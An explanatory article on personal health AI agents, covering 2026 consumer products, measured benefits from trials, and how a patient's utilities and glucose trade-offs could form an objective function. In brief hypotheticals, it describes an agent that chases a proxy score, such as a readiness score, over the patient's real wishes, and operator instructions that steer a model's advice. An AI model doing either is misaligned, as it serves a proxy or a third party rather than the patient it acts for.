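# Personal health AI agents that pursue one patient's goals: benefits, alignment risks and the privacy of continuous health data

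## What is a personal health AI agent?

A personal health AI agent is a computer program that uses one person's health data, keeps a memory of that person, and advises them or acts on their behalf. The data can include hospital records, laboratory results, and continuous heart rate and sleep readings from a watch or other sensor. By late 2026, most of the large technology companies had released or announced something like this, mainly for users in the United States.

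Suppose a 52-year-old woman has a blood test, and the result reaches her phone before her doctor calls. Her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, is 6.2%. The agent finds that her two earlier results were lower, at 5.6% and 5.7%. It also finds that she has slept about an hour less each night since early autumn, and that she started a long course of prednisone, a steroid, at about the same time. Steroids can both raise blood sugar and disturb sleep. Without making a diagnosis, the agent suggests that she ask at her next appointment whether the prednisone could explain the rise and whether it would make sense to repeat the test once the course is over.

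A language model reads the laboratory report and writes the question. It is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it take several steps towards a goal by itself. In the example, it looked at the medication list without being told to. An agent has persistent memory if it stores information from one conversation and uses it in later ones. For example, the woman might mention in spring that she dreads another daily tablet, and the agent would still take this into account in November.

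The woman is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. Alignment is the match between what an AI system actually pursues and what its principal wants or would benefit from. What she wants and what would benefit her can differ, since she may want to hear that 6.2% is nothing to worry about even if that reassurance would not benefit her.

An objective function is one way to state precisely what the agent pursues. It assigns each outcome o a score U(o). If P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to o, the agent picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. Here the actions might be to suggest the question about the steroid, to urge an earlier appointment, or to stay silent. U would have to include scores for a missed case of diabetes, a week of needless worry and a wasted visit.

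Most of what she cares about is hard to measure, so in practice such a rule relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals. HbA1c is one, since what she really wants to avoid is damage to her eyes, kidneys and nerves. Another is the readiness score that Apple (2026) announced for its newest watches. It combines recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score (already a proxy) into a number from 0 to 10, with advice that ranges from "Recover" to "Go For It". The score may well be a decent guide, but an agent that pursued it for its own sake could talk someone out of a hike she had looked forward to all month.

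### Where the agent's goals come from

The model's training, the operator's instructions, the user's requests and stored memories together determine the goals that current products pursue. No single written objective function defines those goals.

In training, the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the replies that score well with human or automatic graders. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes dedicated training for health conversations. To measure progress, the company worked with hundreds of physicians on realistic scenarios and on rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a strong response should do. The rubrics cover qualities such as accuracy, safety, completeness and "appropriate escalation", which means sending the user to a professional when needed. OpenAI does not say there whether the training itself rewards high rubric scores, though the company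 presumably uses them to guide its work to some degree. Either way, the scores measure the quality of a reply, which is a proxy for the patient's health six months later.

The operator is the company or institution that offers the model to the public as a product, and it may also have developed the model. It can write instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that users do not normally see. These can set the tone, rule out topics, or tell the model which services to mention. A hospital and a seller of food supplements could give the same model different instructions, and a patient would then get rather different advice from each.

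The user's contribution to the agent's goals is easier to observe. According to *About Copilot Health*, a help page for Microsoft's health assistant, a user can tell the assistant to change her fitness goal to moderate activity three times a week, and it saves the change in a summary called the Health Profile. She can also dismiss a suggestion, and the assistant considers this when it generates new ones. A user can therefore shape an agent's aims without quite meaning to. For example, someone who dismisses every suggestion about alcohol because she finds the subject unpleasant can influence later suggestions, though perhaps not in the way she would choose on reflection.

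The patient therefore influences the requests and the memories, while the company controls the training and the standing instructions. F-Prime Capital's *The Four AI Agents of Your Health* describes a clearer division among agents with "four different objective functions": an Archivist that keeps the record complete, a Diagnostician that updates the assessment of risk, a Planner that adjusts the health plan and a Guide that explains it to the user. This is an investor's vision of a future market, and the essay does not specify how any of the four functions would score an outcome.

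### Who deploys the agent

A patient can deploy an agent herself by signing up for a consumer product and connecting her records. Her clinic can deploy one for her, or the company that supplies the clinic's records software can build one into the software. An insurer can offer one to its members.

Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, is an example from the clinic's side. Its assistant, Emmie, works within its patient portal, MyChart. In *The Patient-Facing Health Copilot Race*, the physician Dashevsky (2026) writes that Emmie helps patients prepare for visits, explains laboratory results in plain language and suggests health screenings. Dashevsky considers the difficulty of reaching data scattered across clinics, laboratories and devices the biggest obstacle for health assistants. An agent inside the portal has a practical advantage because the record is already there and the patient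 has nothing to connect, but Epic's paying customer is the hospital.

The US health research agency ARPA-H runs a three-year programme called ADVOCATE, for which it selected teams in June 2026. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, reports that the programme aims to produce an autonomous agent that provides specialist care to heart patients at all hours and would be the first of its kind authorised by the Food and Drug Administration. Such an agent would do far more than help a patient prepare a question, but it too may end up on the clinic's side. Which of the three kinds it belongs to will depend on whether the patient, a clinic or an insurer deploys it.

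An insurer's agent could tell the woman which laboratory her plan covers for the repeat blood test, and it would probably have access to every claim her doctors had filed. Emmie might explain her blood result and suggest a screening. All of this could be useful, and on an ordinary day she might not notice much difference between the three, but they differ in who writes their instructions and who pays for them.

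Amazon falls on both sides of this division, as a consumer brand and a provider of care. It owns the primary-care chain One Medical and first built its assistant, Health AI, for that chain, then opened it to a wider public.

### What exists in late 2026

The consumer products arrived close together. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health and Anthropic unveiled Claude for Healthcare (The Next Web, *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*). By March, Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data*, described OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as racing to become the first place consumers turn for healthcare. Around the same time, Amazon expanded access to its assistant, Health AI, on its website and app (Fierce Healthcare, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*). According to Dashevsky, Health AI lets patients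 ask about their own medical records and gives them personalised observations.

Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health on 12 March. Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) promised in *Introducing Copilot Health* that it would include data from more than 50 wearable devices, records from over 50,000 US hospitals and other providers, and laboratory results from the testing company Function. A preview had opened by 2 June, when TechRepublic published *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* (2026), but at first it admitted only US adults with a personal, family or premium subscription to Microsoft 365. Microsoft's launch post for the preview, *Copilot Health*, lists Apple Health as the first source of wearable data, with others to follow. The assistant can also search for doctors by specialty, location, language, gender and accepted insurance. Microsoft keeps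 Copilot Health separate from its general assistant, so conversations there do not carry over into the rest of Copilot.

Google has rebuilt its existing Fitbit app as the Google Health app, which Helgren (2026) announced in May in *A new era for your wellness*, with a rollout from 19 May. Users in the US can add their medical records. The agent in the app is the Google Health Coach, which runs on Google's Gemini models and requires a paid subscription. It comments on the day's data, suggests workouts for a weekly plan and summarises the medical records. Thng (2026), in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, had announced the use of these records in March. Google promotes the coach as available at all hours and able to adapt to the user's health needs, while the small print under Helgren's announcement reads "Not intended for medical purposes". The app is separate from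 the research prototype of a health agent that Google's scientists have tested. Google continues to extend the app, and an update in early November changed the coach and the handling of medical records and glucose readings, according to McNeal (2026), in *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking*.

Apple announced a redesigned Health app on 9 September but had not released it to the public by late November. Apple's *Redesigned Health app expands language support* reported that it was in a test version for developers on 4 November, with a public release due "later this year". On 22 November, Espósito (2026) still listed it as upcoming in *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027*. The app summarises the day's measurements, recommends articles and small habit changes, and calculates a "Health Age" that compares a user's measurements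 with her actual age. It will also offer a blood test covering over 50 markers for $119.

Whether this makes Apple's product an agent is debatable. In *Apple Health, now with AI*, Hilliard (2026), a newsletter writer who tried the test version, found that the AI mostly sorts the user's data and links to human-made articles and videos. He considers this a strength, because a system that selects from prepared material has fewer chances to invent something. This is one enthusiast's impression of unfinished software. If it holds for the released app, Apple's product gives advice only in a weak sense and is the least agent-like of the group.

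### Health in ChatGPT at the end of November 2026

OpenAI describes how its product works in more detail than the other makers do. The January version was a separate space inside ChatGPT, open to a limited group. OpenAI found that over 70% of these users' health-related conversations took place outside that space. For example, people asked about recipes or a weekend trip in an ordinary chat, and an allergy or an injured knee was relevant to the answer. So when OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT to US users on 23 July, it let the assistant use connected health data in any conversation. Potential demand is large, since by OpenAI's count more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week.

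According to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, the product was available on the free plan and the three personal paid plans at the end of November. Users could connect Apple Health on an iPhone or Health Connect on Android, along with supported US patient portals, One Medical and Function Health. Data from an Oura ring or a Garmin watch came in through Apple Health or Health Connect, and the device maker's own scores could be lost in the transfer. Users also reviewed lists of their conditions, medications and family history.

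Once the data have synced, ChatGPT may use them wherever they seem relevant, such as to explain a laboratory result or find a restaurant that can accommodate an allergy. Users can also type "@Health" to request them explicitly. The assistant may send an unprompted update when a new medical record arrives or when it detects a new trend in the sensor data. Its advertised features therefore more or less cover the case of the 6.2% result, from the arrival of the number to the question for the doctor.

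How freely ChatGPT can do all this depends on a permission with four settings: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", the last of which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records. By the end of November, the default was "Allow low-risk actions", which Health inherits from ChatGPT's general rules for plugins, the add-ons that connect it to other services. The help page doesn't list which actions count as low-risk. Judging by the order of the settings, they probably include reading the records. If so, ChatGPT no longer asks before reading them unless the user changes the default. An action that could disclose health information through another plugin, such as sending a training plan to a running partner, triggers a further check that the sharing matches the request, and ChatGPT may ask for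 confirmation.

When a user has memory switched on, ChatGPT can create memories from her conversations about health, but not directly from her synced records. For example, if she explains that she wants to sleep better because her work starts early, ChatGPT can remember that goal and apply it months later.

OpenAI does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, and it directs anyone with urgent symptoms to professional help. The connection is meant for the user's own records, so a daughter who manages her father's care needs a separate account or a closed-off project with uploaded files. ChatGPT also cannot write to a clinic's records, Apple Health or Health Connect. If the woman tells it that she has stopped taking prednisone, ChatGPT's medication list changes but her clinic's does not.

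## What benefits have been measured?

A personal health agent could give its user good answers, change what she does, or improve her health. Each benefit needs separate evidence, because one doesn't guarantee the next. The woman with the 6.2% result could get an excellent explanation of how steroids affect blood sugar and then forget to mention it at her appointment. The most detailed evidence on personal health agents is about the quality of their answers, probably because a panel can judge an answer in minutes, while a change in HbA1c takes months to show.

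### Quality of answers

Wearable devices have long produced plenty of data with little explanation of what it means, according to Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026). Google built a research prototype, the Personal Health Agent, to address this problem. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) found from 1,370 real health questions and a survey of 555 users that people wanted general health knowledge, explanations of their own data, wellness advice, and help with symptoms. A single model with one set of instructions handled this mixture badly in their experiments, so they divided the work among three sub-agents, each a Gemini language model with its own instructions and tools.

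The data science sub-agent does the calculations. If the woman asked whether she had slept worse since the autumn, it would write a plain-language plan that set out which months to compare, how to handle nights when she didn't wear the watch, and which statistical test to use. It would then turn the plan into code and run the code in an isolated environment. If the code failed, the sub-agent would read the error message and try again.

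The domain expert sub-agent supplies medical knowledge. It breaks a question into steps it can check, then searches for evidence on the web, in a US database of medical research or in a collection of population statistics. It examines what it found and repeats the process until it can answer. In the study, the only medical records it could read were blood test results, so it would not have found a prednisone prescription in them.

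The health coach sub-agent uses motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. It asks about the user's goal, then her circumstances and what she has already tried, before recommending anything. One module decides when the agent has enough information to give advice, and another ends the conversation with a summary. The designers added these modules because, with a single prompt, the agent either gave advice too early or kept asking questions and never gave any.

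An orchestrator, also a Gemini model, passes each question to the right sub-agents. The study's preprint, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with the question "How can I improve my sleep based on last week's data?"

1. The orchestrator works out what kind of help the user wants.
2. It puts the coach in charge, with the data science sub-agent in support, and gives each a narrower question.
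3. The data science sub-agent analyses last week's sleep. The coach drafts a reply and checks that it is complete, accurate and coherent, and that it doesn't ask for something the data already contain, such as when the user woke up.
4. After the user has seen the reply, the orchestrator saves the findings to memory, along with any goals, obstacles and preferences she mentioned.

The agent therefore receives the user's goals as notes it can consult later. No step scores possible outcomes against those goals, as an objective function would.

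Heydari and colleagues tested the agent on 11 tasks, which took health experts and ordinary users 1,350 hours. In most of the sub-agent tests, they compared the sub-agent with the same Gemini model without the added structure. They compared the whole agent with a single agent that could analyse data and search the web, and with a "parallel" version in which all three sub-agents answered independently and an orchestrator merged the answers. Much of the test material came from a study of 1,165 Fitbit users who had taken blood tests and filled in questionnaires.

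| Task | Judge | Google's agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a data analysis | Language model, checked against 10 data scientists | 75.6% of points | 53.7% |
| Write the code | 173 tests by 7 data scientists | 75.5% passed at first attempt | 58.4% |
| Answer specialist exam questions | Answer key | 83.6% correct | 81.8% |
| Name the likeliest diagnosis from symptoms | Language model, using the diagnosis each person had reported | 46.1% correct | 41.4% (earlier diagnostic agent) |
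| Personalise an answer | 17 users | 96.9% trustworthy | 38.7% |
| Summarise a person's health data | 5 clinicians | 65% useful or very useful | 30% |
| Coach a user | 31 users | Preferred on 5 of 6 coaching themes | Slightly preferred on 1 |
| Coach a user (same conversations) | 3 health experts | Preferred on all 6 themes | None |
| Whole agent, live conversations | 45 users | First choice of 46.7% | Parallel 28.9%, single 24.4% |
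| Whole agent (same conversations) | 3 health experts | Best quality in 66.7% | Parallel 20.7%, single 12.6% |
| Whole agent, simulated conversations | 20 users and 5 health experts | Preferred by both groups | Same two systems |

The structure helped most with tasks that a language model on its own tends to skip. When planning an analysis, plain Gemini scored 5.3% on checking whether there was enough data to answer the question, while the data science sub-agent scored 66.5%. This check matters for someone who wears her watch only four nights a week and may have too little data. The gain on exam questions was under two percentage points, since the model alone already answered most of them correctly.

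The large gap in trustworthiness is harder to interpret. The 17 users found both systems' answers about equally relevant, but they preferred the domain expert's citations in 77% of comparisons. Citations are a sensible reason to trust an answer, but they could also make a wrong answer more persuasive, and lay raters are not well placed to notice the error. The clinicians' review of the health summaries is more informative on this point. They saw little or no potential for harm in 83% of cases, mild harm in 15%, and moderate to severe harm in 2%.

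On average, experts rated the whole agent 17.1% higher than the other systems, and users rated it 4.6% higher. The researchers believe the experts noticed real differences in quality that laypeople missed, and they may be right. But the two groups also disagreed about empowerment, which users can judge for themselves. This was one of the six coaching themes, and it includes letting users find their own way to a solution. Experts preferred Google's coach on this theme in 69.9% of comparisons, and users in only 48.4%, or about half. If the agent is meant to pursue the patient's own goals, I think the users' verdict probably deserves at least as much weight as the experts'.

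The agent did better in simulated conversations than in live ones. In the preprint, where a language model played the user, experts ranked it best in 80% of cases, compared with 66.7% when real people talked to it. Different experts judged the two sets, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The live test was also somewhat artificial, because the 45 users took on personas with health conditions like their own. The agent was slow, averaging 205 seconds per reply compared with 36 for the single agent. Heydari and colleagues state that they measured the quality of conversations, not lasting changes in behaviour or health.

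A later Google project gave the agent better information about the user's body. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SensorFM on sensor signals from five million people. It learned by filling in missing stretches of data, which requires no medical labels. The team then used what it had learned to predict 35 health measures and personal characteristics, including insulin resistance and the risk of heart disease. SensorFM beat a more conventional model on 34 of them. However, on 6 of the 30 measures where the team made the comparison, it did no better than a model that used only demographic information, such as age and sex.

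Four clinicians then rated health summaries for 31 real people. The agent wrote three versions of each summary: one from the wearable data alone, one with SensorFM's predictions added, and one with actual measurements in place of the predictions. The clinicians gave 1,860 ratings, scoring every version for potential harm, use of context, personalisation, justification and relevance. They rated the summaries with predictions as more personal, more appropriate to the context and safer than those based on wearable data alone. The summaries with predictions did not score statistically significantly worse than those with actual measurements, though a study of 31 people could have missed a modest disadvantage. For the woman in the example, an agent of this kind might identify a possible problem with her blood sugar before any blood test, but the study did not measure whether this would improve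 her health.

Larger collections of test questions don't fill the gap. In *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (November 2026), Mirhosseini and Sefidgar reviewed eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that involve personal health data. Of the 27,801 test questions they could sort by type, 99.5% asked for data analysis, such as a step count or an average night's sleep. The other 0.5% covered advice based on the user's data, checks on data quality, and help deciding what to track. The language model they used for much of the sorting was roughly 85 to 90% accurate, so the exact share is uncertain, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

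The questions also differ from those people ask. Some use terms such as "std", for standard deviation, and one asks how many days the user has slept 519 minutes or less "today". Real users are often vague and expect the assistant to ask what they mean. Yet every benchmark that other researchers can reuse scores a single reply, and one labels questions that need clarification as unanswerable. Only one of the eight covers changes in medication use, which would have been the crucial clue in the prednisone case. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar also point out that people pursue several health goals at once and revise them as they go, which the benchmarks do not test. A high score therefore shows that a model can calculate, but gives little evidence of whether it can find out what a particular patient wants.

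### What people do with the answers

A randomised study in the UK provides the clearest evidence that a good model is not enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults to respond to written medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios and said what care was needed and which conditions had influenced the choice.

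The researchers randomly assigned participants either to one of three chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming a relevant condition, which the control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing.

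Transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to include it in their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent, giving opposite advice to two people who described nearly the same emergency.

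An agent with access to the patient's records could fix part of this. It would have a record of the steroid even if the woman didn't mention it. She would still have to tell it, unprompted or when asked, that her headache came on suddenly, and decide which of its suggestions to take seriously. Bean and colleagues did not test an agent with records or memory, so how much either would help is unknown.

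The three models are also old. They came out in the spring of 2024, and the researchers collected their data between August and October of that year. Newer models know more and may ask better questions. But better medical knowledge alone would probably not close the gap, since the 2024 models already identified the conditions almost every time when they had the full story. Better scores on the usual tests would not prove that the gap had closed, either. When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than real people did.

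The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, so the study measured hypothetical decisions. Someone in real pain might try harder or panic. Lee and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring everyday behaviour in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, a physical activity trial that randomised 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One group received no messages. The other three received short prompts to be active, all from the same collection. The software chose the prompts at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey for another, and by learning from each user's responses for the third.

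After one month, people who received prompts from the learning system walked about 300 more steps a day than those who received none, and about 220 more than those who received random prompts. After two months, the advantage over no prompts was about 210 steps a day, a small gain equal to roughly 4% of what participants walked at the start. Only 7,711 participants entered the main analysis. The comparison with random prompts is still valuable because it separates the effect of tailoring from the effect of receiving any message.

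### Changes in health

The most relevant trial of health benefits is *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis et al., JAMA, 2025). It recruited 368 US adults who were overweight and had prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes (an HbA1c of 6.2%, for example). The trial referred half of them to an AI-powered phone app that sent personalised prompts about diet, activity and weight, and half to a remote programme with a human coach.

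Participants in the trial succeeded if, after 12 months, they had lost at least 5% of their weight, lost at least 4% and exercised for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points. About 32% succeeded in each group. This met the trial's standard for showing that the app was not meaningfully worse than the coaches, but the standard allowed a difference of up to 15 percentage points. In the AI group, 93% of people started the programme, compared with 83% in the coached group, perhaps because the app had no set schedule.

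This is good evidence that software can replace a coach in a well-defined programme, which matters where coaches are scarce. The trial had no group without coaching, so we can't tell how many of the 32% would have succeeded anyway. The app was also much narrower than the agents now on sale. It did not read a patient's full medical record or discuss any topic she raised.

A much smaller trial of insulin dosing had more striking results. Nayak and colleagues (2023) studied 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a daily dose of long-acting insulin. Half of them spoke to a voice assistant at home, which asked for their blood sugar readings and told them how to change the dose under a protocol their clinician had chosen. The other half received usual care. Over eight weeks, 13 of the 16 people with the assistant brought their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of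 the 16 in usual care. The typical patient with the assistant reached the right dose in 15 days, while the typical patient in usual care had not reached it by the end of the trial.

Each group had 16 people, so the true effect could be much smaller. The benefit is still plausible, because patients in usual care often wait weeks for someone to review their readings, while the assistant applied a simple rule every day. The rule didn't account for anything the patient wanted beyond a safe blood sugar level. Automated insulin pumps have a similar target and adjust the dose without a conversation.

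### Which benefits depend on the patient's own goals?

Any competent adviser could provide most of the benefits measured so far. Correct arithmetic, sound medical knowledge and a prompt change of insulin dose help nearly everyone who needs them, whatever their other goals. The diabetes prevention trial set the same targets for all its participants. A woman who cared more about sleeping through the night than about losing 5% of her weight would have counted as a failure if she had achieved only better sleep.

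A patient's goals matter more when good treatment options involve different trade-offs. One patient who dreads another daily tablet might accept a slightly higher HbA1c to avoid it, while another might prefer the tablet to giving up dessert. An agent that knew their preferences could give them different advice based on identical blood results, and both recommendations could be right. This benefit would be hard to detect in average HbA1c, which might even get worse.

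A trial could isolate the effect of pursuing a patient's own goals by giving two groups the same model, data and amount of attention. The agent would work towards standard medical targets in one group and towards goals set by each patient in the other. Researchers would then measure each patient's health and her progress towards the goals she stated at the start, in both groups.

None of the studies described above made that comparison. PEARL had the closest design, but it tailored only the prompts, which all served the same goal of more activity. Google's test of its coach was the closest in subject matter, since the 31 users chose a health concern that interested them. But they rated the conversation as soon as it ended, and nobody checked whether they later achieved what they wanted, such as sleeping better or running further.

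## What would one patient's objective function contain?

To pursue a patient's goals, an agent needs to know what they are and how much of one she would give up for another, because most treatments improve one thing and make another worse. An objective function would express these trade-offs as numbers. Doctors, health economists and engineers have already developed most of the parts it would need.

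### The parts of the function

Medical decision analysis, which dates back to the 1950s, separates how likely each outcome is from how much the patient would value it. Ordinary advice tends to mix the two. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) discusses a short 14-year-old boy with no clear hormone deficiency. Two years of daily growth hormone injections might make him slightly taller or do nothing. His doctor might think this too little to justify the rare side effects, while the boy might think even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth the effort. They could agree on every probability and still disagree about the treatment, so another trial would not resolve their disagreement.

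For a single patient, one could build the function in five steps:

1. List the possible actions and the outcomes that each could lead to.
2. Estimate the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o after each action a, from trials and from the patient's own records.
3. Give each outcome a score U(o) that reflects how much she values it, which decision analysts call its utility.
4. Estimate the burden C(a) of the action itself, such as injections, travel, expense or unwanted messages.
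5. Remove any action that crosses a limit, however well it would score.

From the actions that remain, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

**[sum over all outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o)] − C(a)**

The first part is the familiar expected score, or expected utility, but the burden and the limits are new. An outcome left off the list in step 1 doesn't affect any score, so the result can only be as good as that list. The limits in step 5 differ from a very large burden, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. For a patient who refuses blood transfusions on religious grounds, no gain in survival would make up for receiving one.

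### Years of life and their quality

Health economists use health utility to compare treatments that affect both how long and how well people live. Health utility is a number for how much a person values a state of health, usually from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by the utility of the person's state of health during those years.

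Suppose treatment X gives a patient six years of life with constant fatigue, and treatment Y gives five years without it. If she values life with fatigue at 0.9, X is worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 QALYs and Y is worth 5, so she should choose X. If she values it at 0.7, X is worth only 4.2 and she should choose Y. The two treatments are equal when she values life with fatigue at 5/6, or about 0.83.

Probabilities can change the answer even when the patient's values stay the same. If X causes fatigue in only half of patients, it is worth 6 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 5.1 QALYs to the patient with a utility of 0.7, slightly more than Y. Burdens can also change the answer. If X also requires frequent hospital visits, and she would give up 0.3 of a healthy year to avoid them all, its score falls to 4.8 and Y is better again.

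The arithmetic assumes that the sixth year is worth as much as the first and that fatigue is equally bad in every year, but neither has to be true. A woman whose granddaughter will start school in five and a half years might choose X despite a utility of 0.7, because she wants to be there for it. Her choice would be reasonable, but a QALY calculation would count it as a mistake unless someone had added that day to the list of outcomes.

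### How to measure a patient's utilities

The simplest way to elicit a patient's preferences is to ask her for a rating, for instance from 0 to 100. Ratings are quick, but she doesn't have to give anything up, so they may be a poor guide to what she would choose. Three other methods require her to make a trade-off.

In the standard gamble, she chooses between living for six years with fatigue and taking a gamble that gives her six years in full health with probability p and kills her immediately with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference. If this happens at p = 0.9, her utility for life with fatigue is 0.9, because the gamble is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0. The method includes uncertainty, as real medical decisions do. However, many people are reluctant to gamble with their lives at all, so their answers can reflect a dislike of risk as well as fatigue, and the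 utility may come out too high. The method also works poorly for small problems, because few people can say whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to avoid a daily tablet.

In a time trade-off, the patient says how many years in full health would be as good as six years with fatigue. If she answers 5.4, her utility for life with fatigue is 5.4 / 6 = 0.9. The choice between X and Y is also a time trade-off, since anyone who picks Y when fatigue is certain shows that her utility is 0.83 or lower. Most people find years easier to think about than probabilities. But someone who cares less about the distant future may give up later years readily, which makes fatigue look worse than she finds it. Others refuse to give up any time to avoid a minor problem, even one that bothers them every day.

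In a discrete choice experiment, a patient makes a series of choices between packages, such as six years of life with fatigue and a daily tablet, or five years without fatigue but with a monthly injection. A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain the choices. If fatigue lowers a package's appeal 1.5 times as much as losing a year does, the patient would give up about a year and a half to avoid it. This method can handle several features at once and resembles an actual decision. However, a dozen choices from one person usually leave the weights very uncertain, so researchers tend to combine many people's answers. Some participants also simplify the task by looking at only one or two features.

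Yu and colleagues point out that all of these methods are sensitive to framing. A patient may rate a treatment higher when told it has a 90% chance of survival than when told it has a 10% chance of death. Answers can also change over time. People who live with an illness often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it, so a utility measured in the week of diagnosis may be out of date a year later.

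Interviews also take a lot of time. Yu and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, which is to survey a sample of the population and use its utilities for everyone. In the fatigue example, suppose half of patients have a utility of 0.9 and half have 0.7. The average is 0.8, so X scores 4.8 against 5 for Y. An agent that used the average would recommend Y to everyone, and the patients at 0.9 would each lose 0.4 QALYs by their own utilities.

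An agent would rarely need an exact utility. Here it only needs to know whether the patient's utility is above or below 0.83. If her answers range from 0.88 to 0.95 on different days, the recommendation stays the same. If they range from 0.78 to 0.88, the two treatments are about equally good for her.

### What is a good week of glucose?

Decisions about years of life are rare, but a wearable sensor produces data all day. A continuous glucose monitor, for example, measures glucose every few minutes. The common summary of its readings is time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). This is a proxy for what the patient cares about, and it treats all time outside the range as equally bad. But very low glucose can quickly cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness, while high glucose does most of its damage over years.

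Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, tried to capture how experienced clinicians weigh these dangers. They collected 14-day glucose recordings from 225 adults who used insulin, and asked 330 clinicians from six continents to rank them from best to worst. Each clinician compared five recordings at a time, and each recording received 22 separate rankings. The researchers then looked for the formula that best predicted the combined ranking:

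**GRI = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high**

Each term is a percentage of time. The index is capped at 100, and higher values are worse. Its correlation with the clinicians' rankings was 0.95. The table applies the formula to two invented profiles that each spend 70% of the time in range.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Weight | Profile A: time | Profile A: points | Profile B: time | Profile B: points |
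|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (below 54) | 3.0 | 0% | 0 | 3% | 9.0 |
| Low (54 to under 70) | 2.4 | 2% | 4.8 | 7% | 16.8 |
| In range (70 to 180) | 0 | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| High (above 180, up to 250) | 0.8 | 23% | 18.4 | 18% | 14.4 |
| Very high (above 250) | 1.6 | 5% | 8.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| **Total** | | | **31.2** | | **43.4** |

Profile A is clearly better by this measure, although time in range doesn't distinguish the two. The clinicians' rankings varied just as much. Among real recordings with about 70% of time in range, their percentile rankings ranged from 25 to 62, where 0 is best. Under the measure's weights, 14 minutes of very low glucose (about 1% of a day) counts as much as 54 minutes of high glucose.

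These are the clinicians' weights, and a patient might have different ones. A lorry driver who could lose his licence after a severe low might want to double the weights for low glucose. A woman who watched her father go blind from diabetes might worry more about highs, but she would prefer profile B only if she cut both weights for low glucose to less than about 42% of the clinicians' values. An agent could therefore recommend A to nearly everyone without asking many questions, but it would need to ask more if the two profiles were closer.

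The index has other limits. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a literature review, notes that it is based on clinicians' rankings rather than health outcomes, and that it ignores the time of day. Low glucose at lunch with colleagues is usually less dangerous than the same glucose level at 3 a.m. when the patient is home alone.

Language models have no such formula to inspect, so researchers have to infer how much weight a model gives each outcome from its choices, as a discrete choice experiment does with people. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, asked five commercial models to compare pairs of invented glucose summaries for people with type 1 diabetes. They used the comparisons to work out how each model ranked the profiles, then checked the rankings against time in range and the Glycemia Risk Index. Newer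 models' rankings matched the index more closely than older models' did, across three kinds of insulin treatment.

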